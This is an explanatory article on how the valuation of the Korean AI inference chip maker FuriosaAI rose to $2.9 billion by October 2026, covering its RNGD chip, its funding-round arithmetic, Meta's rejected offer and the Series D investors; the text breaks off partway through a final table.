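# How FuriosaAI's valuation quadrupled to $2.9 billion by October 2026

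## What FuriosaAI makes and how a start-up's valuation is worked out

In October 2026 FuriosaAI, a Seoul company that designs chips for running trained AI models, raised $620 million at a valuation of about $2.9 billion. Its investors had valued it at $735 million in July 2025.

The ratio between the two figures is 3.9, which *FuriosaAI raises $620m at a $2.9bn valuation for its Nvidia rival chips* (Dina, 2026) rounded to a quadrupling. Such a rise can come from a better product, more sales, investors' greater interest in the whole industry and, in part, the new cash in the company's account. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the chip and of how a private company's valuation is calculated.

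### The company and its chips

June Paik (Baek Jun-ho in Korean newspapers) founded FuriosaAI in 2017 with two other engineers. The three had worked for chipmakers such as AMD, Qualcomm and Samsung Electronics, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. The company is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. A fabless start-up avoids the cost of a factory, but it still has to pay for years of engineering, and then for wafers and memory, before it sells anything. In 2021 Paik planned to spend more than 100 billion won on the next chip, when the company had raised 80 billion won ($68 million) in total, according to KED Global's *Korean startup FuriosaAI's Warboy overtakes Nvidia* (2021). A start-up with costs like these has to keep raising money from investors.

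FuriosaAI released its first chip, Warboy, in 2021 for computer vision, the task of recognising what is in images and video. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, it detected objects and classified images about 1.5 times as fast as Nvidia's T4, a much more expensive card. Samsung's foundry made it on a 14-nanometre process. When SEMIFIVE, the design-services firm whose platform FuriosaAI had used, announced the start of volume production, Warboy was already running in a large Korean cloud data centre. I would give Warboy little weight in explaining the 2026 valuation.

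 It predates the boom in large language models, which put quite different demands on a chip.

FuriosaAI built its second chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"), for those models. It introduced RNGD in 2024, and mass production began in January 2026, according to Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026). The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the chip on a 5-nanometre process. Customers buy it as a card that plugs into an ordinary server, or as a complete server with eight cards. Korean sources call it an NPU (neural processing unit). The broader English term is AI accelerator, which means a chip that does the arithmetic for AI models.

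### Why memory and electricity limit inference

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, many chips run text through the model for weeks and adjust the weights a little at each step. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as the model has users. Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the cost of inference determines whether AI services are economically viable.

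The two jobs load a chip differently. In training, or when a model first takes in a prompt, the chip can work on many words at once, and its speed at arithmetic is usually the limit. But a model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, count about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights fetched. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do 591 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with a single user more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle. Yuan and Long are arguing for a competing card with cheaper memory, but the 591 figure follows from Nvidia's own specifications.

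The speed of an answer depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read per second. Most large AI accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, with a thousand or more connections per stack. HBM has not kept pace with processors. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. HBM also became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte from 2023 to 2025.

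Operators partly solve this problem by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. Yuan and Long estimate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the limit. But each user also needs memory for a cache of their conversation. The weights of Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, take up 140 GB at 16-bit precision, and one very long conversation (128,000 tokens) adds another 43 GB, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

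Electricity matters because moving data takes far more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Those figures are for an old manufacturing process, but the gap remains wide on newer ones. Power is also hard to get. The International Energy Agency found in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres' demand grew by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity as a whole. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reported an analysis in which the insurance broker Howden put the growth of data-centre demand at 19% a year and that of the grid at 2%. FuriosaAI wants to sell to operators who cannot get a bigger grid connection and so can sell more AI only by getting more tokens out of each kilowatt.

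### What RNGD's figures mean

The RNGD column below comes from FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card*, and the H100 column comes from a comparison in FuriosaAI's *RNGD Product Page*. The last two rows are ratios of the rows above them.

| | RNGD | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 48 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 512 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
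| Maximum design power | 180 W | 700 W |
| Bandwidth per watt | 8.3 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s |
| Operations per byte fetched | 341 | 591 |

Each card's 48 GB of memory limits which models fit on it. Llama 3 8B, a small model, takes 16 GB at 16-bit precision and leaves plenty of room for users' caches. The 70B version would nearly fill three cards, so in practice it needs four, or two if the operator stores the weights at 8 bits.

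With 1.5 TB/s of bandwidth, a card can read those 16 GB about 94 times a second, so a single user of the small model can get at most 94 tokens a second. Real chips fall short of such limits by very different margins. In tests with one user at a time, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that Nvidia's modest L4 reached 81% of its peak bandwidth and the H100 only 27%. Data sheets alone therefore cannot show how RNGD compares with an H100 in use.

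RNGD stands out more for its low power use than for its speed. It has less than half the memory bandwidth of an H100, a 2022 design, but uses about a quarter of the power. The speed gap is much wider with the newest hardware. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin generation has eight stacks of HBM4, each faster than RNGD's two HBM3 stacks combined.

In sustained use, the cooling has to remove up to 180 watts of heat from each card. (FuriosaAI's technical documentation still gives an older figure of 150 watts.) The server's fans can remove 180 watts per card, so a data centre can install the cards without the liquid cooling that many of the most powerful AI systems require. FuriosaAI rates its eight-card server at 3 kilowatts and assumes 6.5 kilowatts for a server with eight of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 cards. A rack with a 15-kilowatt supply would therefore hold five FuriosaAI servers or two Nvidia ones. The number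 of tokens each rack produces is what matters commercially, and in FuriosaAI's own tests RNGD produced up to twice as many per kilowatt.

### How a funding round sets a price

A listed company's share price changes every few seconds, but a private company's is set only when it sells shares, perhaps once a year, and negotiates the price with a handful of investors. The private company's valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the great majority that were not sold.

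Take an invented company with 100 shares, which at its last round were worth $1 each. It now sells 25 new shares at $3.

| | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 100 | 125 |
| Price per share | $1 | $3 |
| Valuation | $100 | $375 |

At the new price, the 100 old shares are worth $300. This is the pre-money valuation, the company's value before the new investment. Adding the investors' $75 gives the post-money valuation of $375, the figure that companies usually announce. The valuation is now 3.75 times what it was, but the share price has only tripled, so ten old shares have gone from $10 to $30. The other $75 of the increase in valuation is the cash the investors put in.

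Investors call the change in share price the step-up. Outsiders seldom know the number of shares, but they can estimate the step-up by dividing the new pre-money valuation by the old post-money one, here $300 by $100. The estimate is slightly off if the company issued other shares between the rounds, for instance to employees. For FuriosaAI's 2026 round, the same division gives about 3.1, well below the fourfold increase in the headlines.

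The same calculation works for the July 2025 round. Wowtale (2025) reported a pre-money valuation of 830 billion won and 170 billion won in new investment, which makes a post-money valuation of 1 trillion won and gives the new investors a 17% stake. Wowtale put the post-money valuation at about $770 million, while FuriosaAI gave $735 million and noted that its dollar figures were approximate. The won figures are more reliable because the deal was in won.

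A post-money valuation can also overstate what the whole company is worth, because the new investors usually buy better shares than the founders and employees hold. These preferred shares typically give investors the right to get back what they paid before ordinary shareholders receive anything, if someone buys the company or it closes down. Investors can give up that right by converting to ordinary shares, which they will do when their percentage of the sale is worth more than their money back.

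Suppose the 25 new shares in the example are of this kind, and the investors think the company is equally likely to be sold for $525 or in a fire sale for $45. In the good case they convert and take their 20%, which is $105. In the bad case they take the whole $45, and everyone else gets nothing. On average they receive $75, which is what they paid, so $3 a share was a fair price for them. But the company is worth the average of $525 and $45, or $285. The announced $375 is almost a third too high because it also applies the price of the protected shares to the unprotected ones.

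The size of this effect at FuriosaAI depends on the rights attached to the Series D shares. It may well be smaller than in the example, because preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a company lists on the stock exchange. The protection therefore loses value as a listing gets nearer, and Financial News placed this investment at the pre-IPO stage.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether $3 was a sensible price. One common check is the sales multiple, which is the valuation divided by yearly sales. If the invented company had sales of $5 a year at the first round and $10 at the second, its multiple rose from 20 to 37.5. The 3.75-fold rise in valuation therefore combines a doubling of sales with a 1.875-fold rise in what investors will pay for each dollar of sales. The multiple can rise for reasons inside the company, such as a large order or a chip finally reaching production,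 or because investors have started paying more for every company of its kind.

The multiple of sales is an unreliable guide to a young chip company's value, because sales are small, one delivery can double them, and investors are mostly paying for revenue they expect several years out. This applies to FuriosaAI. In June 2026, Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at KB Securities, described its revenue as modest and noted that it was still making losses.

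## Earlier prices, from the 2017 seed round to $735 million in July 2025

FuriosaAI raised money in five rounds before the Series D. In the last of these, in July 2025, investors paid at most about a fifth more per share than in the previous round in 2023. Over the next fifteen months the share price roughly tripled. The valuation may therefore have quadrupled because FuriosaAI was underpriced in July 2025. The best evidence on whether it was comes from the earlier rounds and a takeover offer from Meta.

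### Five rounds in eight years

| Round | Date | Amount | Main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2017 | Not published | Naver, DSC Investment, KDB Capital | Not published |
| Series A | Probably 2019 | More than 10 billion won, including the seed round | Not published | Not published |
| Series B | May 2021 | 80 billion won ($72 million) | Aion Asset Management, IMM Investment, Naver, DSC Investment, Korea Development Bank | Not published |
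| Series C | August 2023 | Roughly 60–70 billion won (estimate) | Krafton and others | About 680 billion won (secondary source) |
| Series C bridge | February–July 2025 | 170 billion won ($125 million) | Korea Development Bank, Industrial Bank of Korea, Keistone Partners, PI Partners and others | 830 billion won pre-money, 1 trillion won ($735 million) post-money |

Naver, which runs South Korea's largest internet portal, was the first investor. Its start-up arm, D2SF, began backing the founders while they were preparing to set up the company, according to Buaeri's *Naver Makes Follow-up Investment in AI Semiconductor Startup 'PuriOsaAI'*. The venture capital firm DSC Investment and KDB Capital, a subsidiary of the state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB), also bought seed shares. Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026) noted that DSC has joined every round since.

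The seed price is not public, but a later report allows a rough upper limit. In February 2025, Asia Economy's *Will a 100x Jackpot Hit?* reported that the seed investors could make nearly 100 times their money if Meta bought FuriosaAI. People in the industry thought the company might be worth about 1 trillion won on listing. If each share was worth a hundredth as much in 2017, and FuriosaAI had issued no shares since, the company would have been worth about 10 billion won then, or roughly $9 million. It has issued many more shares since, so the true figure was lower.

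Little is known about the Series A, which probably took place in 2019, the year a firm quoted by Asia Economy invested. That year FuriosaAI was one of three start-ups among the 15 participants in MLPerf, the benchmark in which Warboy later beat Nvidia's T4. The company had raised more than 10 billion won by the time Paik gave a talk at the Korean university KAIST in autumn 2020, according to KAIST's *Program Operation Performance*.

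FuriosaAI's Series B in May 2021 was much larger, at 80 billion won. Naver described it as the largest investment in any Korean semiconductor start-up. Aion Asset Management supplied 14 billion won of the round through a government policy fund (Kim, 2021, *AI chip startup FuriosaAI wraps up $70 mn Series B round*). That September, KED Global gave 80 billion won as the company's total funding, evidently leaving out the earlier rounds. Paik said the money would help develop a next-generation chip for launch in the second half of 2022. That chip was presumably RNGD, which FuriosaAI unveiled in August 2024, about two years after that target.

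The Series C is the first round with a reported valuation, but reporting on it is limited. Demoday's *퓨리오사AI 비즈니스모델 분석*, a business profile on a Korean start-up site, dates the round to August 2023, names the games company Krafton as an investor and puts the valuation at about 680 billion won. Asia Economy gave about 700 billion won for a round in 2024. A round can stay open for months, which may explain the different dates, and the two valuations are close enough that the true figure was probably near them.

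Subtraction suggests that the Series C raised roughly 60–70 billion won. That is what remains of Demoday's total of 331 billion won by October 2025 after removing 170 billion for the bridge round, 80 billion for the Series B, and 10–20 billion for the seed round and Series A. The estimate fits with the $115 million over four rounds that Data Center Dynamics gave as FuriosaAI's funding before the bridge.

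Demoday does not specify whether the 680 billion won was pre-money or post-money. If it was post-money, the bridge round's 830 billion won was 1.22 times as high. If it was pre-money, the company was worth about 745 billion won after the Series C, and the bridge round valued it at only 1.11 times that. Either way, the gain was small for two years in which investors were very keen on AI and FuriosaAI turned RNGD from a plan into a chip that customers could test. Investors apparently paid little extra for a working chip that had not yet sold.

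### Meta's offer

Meta was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips and wanted to depend less on Nvidia. It already used its own inference chip for tasks such as ranking posts and recommending advertisements. In October 2024 it began considering AI chip companies in the United States, Israel and elsewhere as possible acquisitions, and at the start of 2025 it opened talks with FuriosaAI.

The talks became public on 11 February 2025, when Forbes reported that the two companies might reach a deal within the month, but no deal followed that month. On 24 March, Paik told employees that FuriosaAI would not continue the negotiations, and he told Meta the same, according to The Korea Times' *FuriosaAI rejects Meta's $800 mil. takeover offer* (2025). Neither company would comment for Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Rejects Meta’s $800 Million Offer* (2025), so the public account of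 the offer comes from unnamed people who knew about the talks.

Those people put the offer at $800 million, which Korean newspapers converted to about 1.2 trillion won. KED Global's *Meta in talks to acquire Korean fabless chip startup FuriosaAI* (2025) had reported in February that FuriosaAI was already trying to raise money at a valuation of about 800 billion won ($550 million). Meta's offer was about 50% higher. The press reports didn't include the form of payment or how much of it would have depended on the engineers staying.

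The talks reportedly ended because the two sides could not agree on the direction of the business or its organisation after a purchase, not because of price. TechRadar's *South Korea's hottest AI hardware startup reportedly said no to $800m acquisition* attributes this account to an insider who spoke to the Korean newspaper Maeil Business. McNamee's *FuriosaAI turns down US$800m bid from Meta* draws on the same newspaper and adds that people inside FuriosaAI had debated the price and that Paik was unhappy with other terms.

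The disagreement over direction was probably about who would get the chips. In Demoday's view, RNGD would have become a chip for Meta alone, while FuriosaAI wanted to sell it to everyone. Taipei Times (2025) reported that about a dozen potential customers, including LG AI Research and the oil company Saudi Aramco, were due to test samples in the first half of 2025.

A company in the middle of selling shares has an obvious interest in letting it be known that it turned down a rich buyer on principle, so the insider's account calls for some caution. But it is plausible. Meta planned to invest up to $65 billion in 2025, and $800 million is little more than 1% of that. If another $100 million or $200 million would have settled the matter, Meta could easily have found it. (Meta may also have thought that FuriosaAI was not worth any more, in which case price mattered after all.)

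When Paik refused Meta's offer, he held 18.4% of the company, which would have been worth about $147 million at Meta's price, before any adjustment for the preferred shareholders' rights. Some of his investors had been looking forward to a sale, and the firm that had invested in 2019 told Asia Economy that investors hoped for this kind of exit more than any other. But FuriosaAI had only about 150 employees, most of them engineers, and Meta would have been buying the team as much as the chip. It would have made little sense to do so against the wishes of Paik, who led the team.

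FuriosaAI was also in a strong enough position to refuse Meta. Recent tests of RNGD had gone well, and KDB had signed a letter of intent to invest 30 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *"Rejected Meta's Proposal"... PuriosaAI Begins Development of Independent Chip*. The company expected to have about 70 billion won within a month. One of its investors had told Asia Economy in February that many others besides Meta were waiting to invest.

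Meta's offer was useful information for later investors because Meta designs chips itself and had spent months in talks, so it could probably judge RNGD better than most venture capital firms. Investors and analysts kept using the bid as a reference point. In June 2026, Financial News, drawing on KB Securities, still cited the 1.2 trillion won offer as a sign of big technology companies' interest.

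However, Meta would have controlled the company, directed its engineers and kept any savings on Nvidia chips, whereas an investor with 3% of the shares makes money only if the shares become more valuable. The refusal also made an early sale to a large company less likely. People familiar with Paik's plans told reporters that FuriosaAI would raise more capital and eventually list on the stock exchange, so anyone buying shares after March 2025 was mostly betting on a successful listing.

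### The bridge round of July 2025

FuriosaAI announced the bridge round four months after refusing Meta. It had opened the round before that refusal, in the second half of 2024, according to Choo (2025), in *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Becomes South Korea’s Latest AI Unicorn*. The venture capital firm CRIT Ventures, an early investor, put in 2 billion won in February 2025, Wowtale reported at the time.

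FuriosaAI sought a valuation of about 800 billion won in February and closed the round in July at nearly the same price, a pre-money valuation of 830 billion. It raised 170 billion won, more than double the 70 billion it had been hoping for in March.

In the meantime FuriosaAI had turned down an offer worth 50% more, and LG had adopted RNGD for its own AI models. This news seems to have brought in more investors without making them pay much more, probably because FuriosaAI had already agreed terms with the early investors. Raising the price for later investors halfway through a round is possible but awkward, and FuriosaAI, which was about to order wafers and memory for mass production, may well have preferred raising 170 billion won quickly to negotiating at length.

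The total brought the post-money valuation to exactly 1 trillion won, which may be another reason for the amount raised. South Koreans widely treat that figure as the threshold for a "unicorn", although it is well short of the $1 billion that the word usually means elsewhere, as KoreaTechDesk pointed out.

More than 40 institutions took part, and Wowtale listed what the main ones paid. The last column shows each amount divided by the post-money valuation of 1 trillion won.

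| Investor | Billion won | Share of the round | Stake in FuriosaAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Development Bank | 30 | 18% | 3.0% |
| Industrial Bank of Korea and two affiliates | 21 | 12% | 2.1% |
| Keistone Partners | 20 | 12% | 2.0% |
| PI Partners | 13.2 | 8% | 1.3% |
| Eugene-Growth Finance Fund | 11.6 | 7% | 1.2% |
| Daesung Private Equity | 5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| Kakao Investment | 3 | 2% | 0.3% |
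| More than 30 others | 66.2 | 39% | 6.6% |

The two state-backed banks and their affiliates supplied 30% of the money. KDB Capital had already invested in the seed round, and a government policy fund had supplied more than a sixth of the Series B. Since the state was already a substantial investor when the company was worth 1 trillion won, its presence alone can't explain the later rise, though the size of its investment might.

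Private equity firms put in about 40 billion won, just under a quarter of the round. They rarely buy into companies whose technology and market are still uncertain, and FuriosaAI saw their investment as recognition of its technology and commercial prospects, according to Asia Economy. But the firms may equally have cared about the approaching listing, which would give them a way to sell their shares.

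No investor on the list took more than about 3% of the company. An investor putting in a few billion won usually accepts a price someone else negotiated, because studying the chip and its market would cost too much for such a small stake. The number of investors shows that many people found 830 billion won acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that they had worked out what FuriosaAI was worth.

The bridge round raised about as much as FuriosaAI had raised in the previous seven years. The company put the round at $125 million and its total funding at $246 million, which leaves $121 million for the four earlier rounds. It planned to spend the new money on producing RNGD in volume and designing its third chip.

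### Sales and losses in 2024

In 2024, the last full year before the bridge round, FuriosaAI had revenue of $2.3 million, down 18.3% from 2023, and a net loss of $109 million, according to Asia Business Outlook.

The fall in revenue means little, because Warboy was three years old by then and customers were only starting to test RNGD. Investors can't have based the July 2025 price on past sales. The $735 million valuation was about 320 times sales of $2.3 million, and it would still have been about 160 times sales if they had doubled. Investors must have based the price on what they expected RNGD to earn, so a modest change in those expectations could change it a lot.

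The loss is harder to interpret. At 2024 exchange rates, $109 million is about 150 billion won, and FuriosaAI had raised only about 160 billion won in total by then. It is not credible that the company spent 150 billion won more than it earned in a single year. To do so, it would have needed to save nearly all of its investors' money until 2024, but it had been paying engineers since 2017 and had already brought one chip to market. Spending that much would also be inconsistent with its confidence the following March, when it had about 150 employees and felt able to turn Meta down.

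A large part of the loss was therefore probably an accounting charge, likely caused by the type of share that FuriosaAI sells to investors. *수은, 퓨리오사AI에 200억 직접투자...첫 벤처기업 지분투자* (문, 2026) reported that the Export-Import Bank of Korea bought redeemable convertible preferred shares when it invested 20 billion won in June 2026. Holders of redeemable shares can ask for their money back under certain conditions. Korean start-ups commonly raise money by selling such shares.

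Korea's version of the international accounting standards, which a company has to adopt before it lists, often treats such shares as debt. In many cases the company must also restate the debt, or the part that comes from the right to convert, at its current value each year. If an investor pays 10 billion won for preferred shares and the company's share price then doubles, the investor's right is worth about 20 billion won. The company records an additional 10 billion won of debt and a loss of the same size, even though no money has left the company. The debt disappears when the investor converts to ordinary shares.

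Under these rules, a start-up reports larger losses as its valuation rises. Many unlisted companies use Korea's simpler domestic standards, under which the same shares count as equity, so a higher valuation creates no such loss.

By a rough calculation, this effect could account for about half of the reported loss. FuriosaAI's valuation rose by about 150 billion won between the Series C and the pre-money price of the bridge round. If outside investors held half of the company in preferred shares, and the whole increase fell in the 2024 accounts, the charge would be about 75 billion won. Both assumptions are guesses, and interest on the debt could add to the total. The other half of the loss, about $55 million, would be a plausible amount for a company to spend while preparing a 5-nanometre chip for production.

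Asia Business Outlook reported only the net loss. The operating loss, which excludes charges of this kind, would be a much better guide to how quickly FuriosaAI was using up its money. Without that figure, $109 million is best read as an upper limit on what the company lost from its operations in 2024. It isn't evidence that the company needed $100 million a year to stay open when the bridge investors bought in.

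### Was $735 million a low starting point?

The bridge round valued FuriosaAI at about $610 million before the new investment, 24% less than Meta's $800 million offer. In won the gap was about 30%, because the won had gained against the dollar in the meantime. Newspapers often compared Meta's offer with the round's $735 million valuation, which suggests a discount of 8%, but the $735 million includes $125 million of new cash that the company did not have when Meta made its offer.

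The next table shows what would have happened if FuriosaAI had raised the same 170 billion won at Meta's price. The last row uses the October 2026 post-money valuation of about 3.8 trillion won from 전 (2026), *퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조*.

| | Actual price | Meta's price |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation, July 2025 | 830 billion won | 1.2 trillion won |
| New money | 170 billion won | 170 billion won |
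| Post-money valuation | 1 trillion won | 1.37 trillion won |
| New investors' stake | 17% | 12% |
| October 2026 valuation as a multiple | 3.8 | 2.8 |

There are decent reasons to think the actual price was somewhat low. FuriosaAI had largely settled it by February 2025, before the news about LG and before Meta's price was known. Choo reported that investors wanted more shares than the company was selling, which usually means it could have charged more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because start-ups like to announce that a round was oversubscribed. The existing shareholders also gave up 17% of the company, when at Meta's price they would have given up 12% for the same money.

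But Meta's price is too high a benchmark because its offer was for control of the whole company, and no investor is known to have offered to buy a small stake at a 1.2 trillion won valuation. Nor was 830 billion won obviously cheap for a company that had sold $2.3 million of chips in a year and had not yet begun mass-producing its main product, RNGD. If investors had waited until RNGD was proven, they would have paid more but taken less risk, so part of the later rise in valuation is ordinary compensation for investing earlier.

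A fair price in July 2025 was probably between those in the two columns. The low-base explanation is strongest if Meta valued FuriosaAI correctly and small investors should have paid the same price, but even then the company's valuation rose 2.8-fold in fifteen months.

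## The Series D of October 2026, its investors and its price

FuriosaAI announced its Series D on the evening of 28 October 2026 in New York, the morning of 29 October in Seoul, according to Nexithon Technologies. The company raised 820 billion won ($620 million) at a valuation of about 3.8 trillion won ($2.9 billion), including the new money. FuriosaAI and its largest investor had agreed on the price several months earlier, probably by the end of May, and people in the industry were already talking of about 3 trillion won in January. Orders and sales from the summer of 2026 therefore can't explain the rise.

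### From the first plan to the closing

Bloomberg first reported the round on 19 January. FuriosaAI had hired Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset Securities to help it raise $300–500 million before a stock market listing, according to BusinessWorld's version of the story, *AI chip startup FuriosaAI plans 500 m round before IPO* (2026). Bloomberg gave no valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer FuriosaAI reportedly raising up to $500M* (2026). Six days later, KoreaTechDesk reported that unnamed industry officials estimated the valuation at around 3 trillion won.

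The plan changed several times over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Size of the round | Valuation | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | $300–500 million (up to about 740 billion won) | About 3 trillion won, an industry estimate | As early as 2027 |
| First half of the year | Up to 700 billion won | Not reported | 2027–2028 |
| 28 May–20 June | 800 billion won | About 3 trillion won pre-money, 3.8 trillion post-money | Not reported |
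| 28 July | About 800 billion won, payable by early August | 3.4 trillion won | Second half of 2028 |
| 29 October (Seoul) | 820 billion won | About 3.8 trillion won post-money | No new date |

In January, FuriosaAI was about to receive its first mass-produced chips from TSMC and needed money to order more. Most of its investors had been purely financial, but a spokesperson told KoreaTechDesk that the company was now also talking to strategic investors, meaning companies with their own business reasons to invest, in the United States, Asia and the Middle East.

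In May, the South Korean state agreed to invest in FuriosaAI. On the 12th, the company told the visiting chairman of the country's financial regulator that it planned to raise several hundred billion won, The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Okwon Visits FuriosaAI* reported. On the 28th, a committee of the National Growth Fund, a state-backed fund for strategic industries, approved a plan for 800 billion won. The fund was to supply 370 billion, the state-owned KDB 30 billion and private investors the other 400 billion, according to Digital Today's *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI*. Headlines such as The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI* wrongly attributed the whole sum to the fund.

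FuriosaAI expected to have all the money by early August, according to ETNews's *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* (2026). It announced the completed round almost three months later. The reason for the delay is not public, but the private half of the money is the most likely cause. In May, Digital Today listed the expected private investors as five Korean institutions and unspecified "overseas investors". Two of the five, Korea Investment Partners and Woori Financial Group, are not among the investors FuriosaAI named in October, although they may have taken part without being named. The investors it named include six foreign firms. FuriosaAI may have needed the extra months to replace Korean money that had fallen through, or to finish negotiating with the foreign firms.

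The investors paid at different times, and the Export-Import Bank of Korea had already invested its 20 billion won in June. The delay means that the last investors had not yet paid in August, but it does not necessarily mean that FuriosaAI was short of cash then.

The round ended well above its original target, 전 reported. That is true in dollars, since $620 million is 24% more than the top of January's range. In won the margin was only 11%, because the won had strengthened from about 1,480 to the dollar to about 1,320. And compared with the 800 billion won plan of May, FuriosaAI raised just 20 billion won more, which is exactly the amount that the Export-Import Bank put in. Private investors filled the half reserved for them, but the totals give no sign of a rush to buy at this price. (FuriosaAI may also have turned money away to avoid issuing more shares.)

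### Who led the round and who else invested

The National Growth Fund was the largest investor. It invested $280 million, two and a half times as much as all the foreign investors combined, and 전 described it as leading the round.

A lead investor normally invests the most and negotiates the price. The fund may not have negotiated much, because the estimate of 3 trillion won was circulating four months before its committee voted. It seems more likely that FuriosaAI and its two advisers proposed a price and the fund accepted it, although an investor supplying 45% of the money could have insisted on a lower one.

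Infinitum, an American investment firm that had earlier led a large investment in the chip company Groq, was the largest foreign investor. The amount it invested is not public, but if the six foreign firms that FuriosaAI named supplied the whole $110 million, Infinitum must have invested more than $18 million, the average for the six.

Most of the dollar figures below come from FuriosaAI's press release, which Design & Reuse reprinted as *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*. The won figures for the foreign investors and UAMCO and the dollar figure for the Export-Import Bank are converted at the round's exchange rate. The amount for other new Korean investors is the round's total minus everyone else's investment. The last column shows the stake each group bought in this round alone.

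| Investor | Million dollars | Billion won | Share of the round | Stake bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | 280 | 370 | 45% | 9.7% |
| Existing shareholders, including KDB | 125 | 170 | 20% | 4.3% |
| Foreign investors | 110 | 145 | 18% | 3.8% |
| UAMCO | 30 | 40 | 5% | 1.0% |
| Export-Import Bank of Korea | 15 | 20 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Hanwha Asset Management and other new Korean investors | 60 | 75 | 10% | 2.1% |
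| Total | 620 | 820 | 100% | 21.4% |

The groups in the press release overlap only in KDB's $22 million, which is part of the $125 million from existing shareholders and is also the 30 billion won that the government's plan counted as state money in May. Naver invested through NAVER Ventures, its Silicon Valley arm, but FuriosaAI treated it as an existing shareholder, not a foreign one.

The National Growth Fund, KDB and the Export-Import Bank, all state institutions, supplied 420 billion won, or 51% of the round. The total state-backed share is slightly higher because KDB Capital also invested an unpublished amount. State-backed banks and their affiliates had supplied 30% of the bridge round in July 2025.

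Hanwha must have supplied less than $30 million of the remaining $60 million, because FuriosaAI called UAMCO, which invested $30 million, the largest new Korean investor after the National Growth Fund. At least one other institution, and probably several, supplied the rest.

### What the investors stood to gain

The investors had quite different reasons for paying the same price, so their decisions are not equally good evidence of what FuriosaAI was worth.

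The National Growth Fund and KDB wanted a return, but they also wanted South Korea to have its own maker of AI chips. An official at the Financial Services Commission, the regulator, told The Asia Business Daily that the money should cover FuriosaAI's expensive start of mass production. The Export-Import Bank finances Korean exports, and FuriosaAI was preparing to sell much more abroad. The bank had never before invested directly in a start-up. Investors with these aims can reasonably pay more than those seeking only a return.

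Existing shareholders had a reason to invest again, because the round would dilute their stakes. An investor with 1% of FuriosaAI before the round would own 0.78% afterwards if it bought nothing, and would have to spend 8.2 billion won to stay at 1%. The existing shareholders invested 170 billion won, as much as the entire bridge round had raised, which limited new investors to about 17% of the company.

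The existing investors also benefited from a high price. A venture capital fund usually values its holdings at the latest round's price and reports that value to its own backers. A fund that bought 10 billion won of shares in the bridge round could now report them as worth nearly 30 billion won. If it spent another 1 billion won on shares priced 20% too high, it would lose far less on them than it had gained on paper from the old ones. All three seed investors bought again, and two bridge investors, Nextrans and Kakao Investment, put in more than they had the year before. These purchases are good evidence of their confidence in the company, but weaker evidence that 3.8 trillion won was the right valuation.

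NAVER Ventures' general partner, Yong Jung Park, explained the investment in the press release by saying that the firm looks for companies that have proved their technology and are about to prove their business, and that it could help FuriosaAI grow in North America.

The foreign firms were mostly betting on a profitable listing or sale. The Information reported in 2026 that venture capitalists were keener on chip start-ups than they had been in years, partly because of a $20 billion deal between Nvidia and Groq and signs that other large companies were looking for chip firms to buy. Infinitum's chief investment officer, John Yetimoglu, instead stressed how few companies had taken an advanced AI chip into volume production, and pointed to FuriosaAI's customers Samsung SDS and LG. Both motives are plausible, but an investor would be unlikely to mention a quick resale in a press release about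 a company that had recently turned down Meta.

Two of the five foreign investors had closer ties to the business. Cisco Investments belongs to Cisco, which sells networking equipment to data centres and could gain a business partner as well as a financial return. QUDA Capital Partners, from Singapore, belongs to Charlie Foo, a former senior manager at Nvidia and at the networking company Mellanox. Foo knows the market well, but he is also FuriosaAI's principal adviser, so QUDA's investment is not an independent judgement of the company. The other three were NeoFort Holding of Abu Dhabi and two American technology investors, Jericho Capital and Worldline Capital. FuriosaAI had found investors in all three regions it mentioned in January, but Cisco is the only large technology company among them.

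UAMCO and Hanwha were new investors in FuriosaAI and had no obvious motive other than profit. UAMCO is an unusual backer for a chip start-up because South Korean banks set it up to buy bad loans.

New investors other than the state institutions contributed at most about $200 million, just under a third of the round, for about 7% of the company. Their investment is the best evidence that investors with no earlier stake and no policy goal found the price acceptable. It was also well above the $125 million that FuriosaAI raised from all investors in the bridge round. But the state had already promised half the money for the Series D when these investors joined, and they might have offered less without that promise.

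### How much the price rose

The next table works out the increase in both currencies.

| | Dollars | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Post-money valuation, July 2025 | 735 million | 1.0 trillion |
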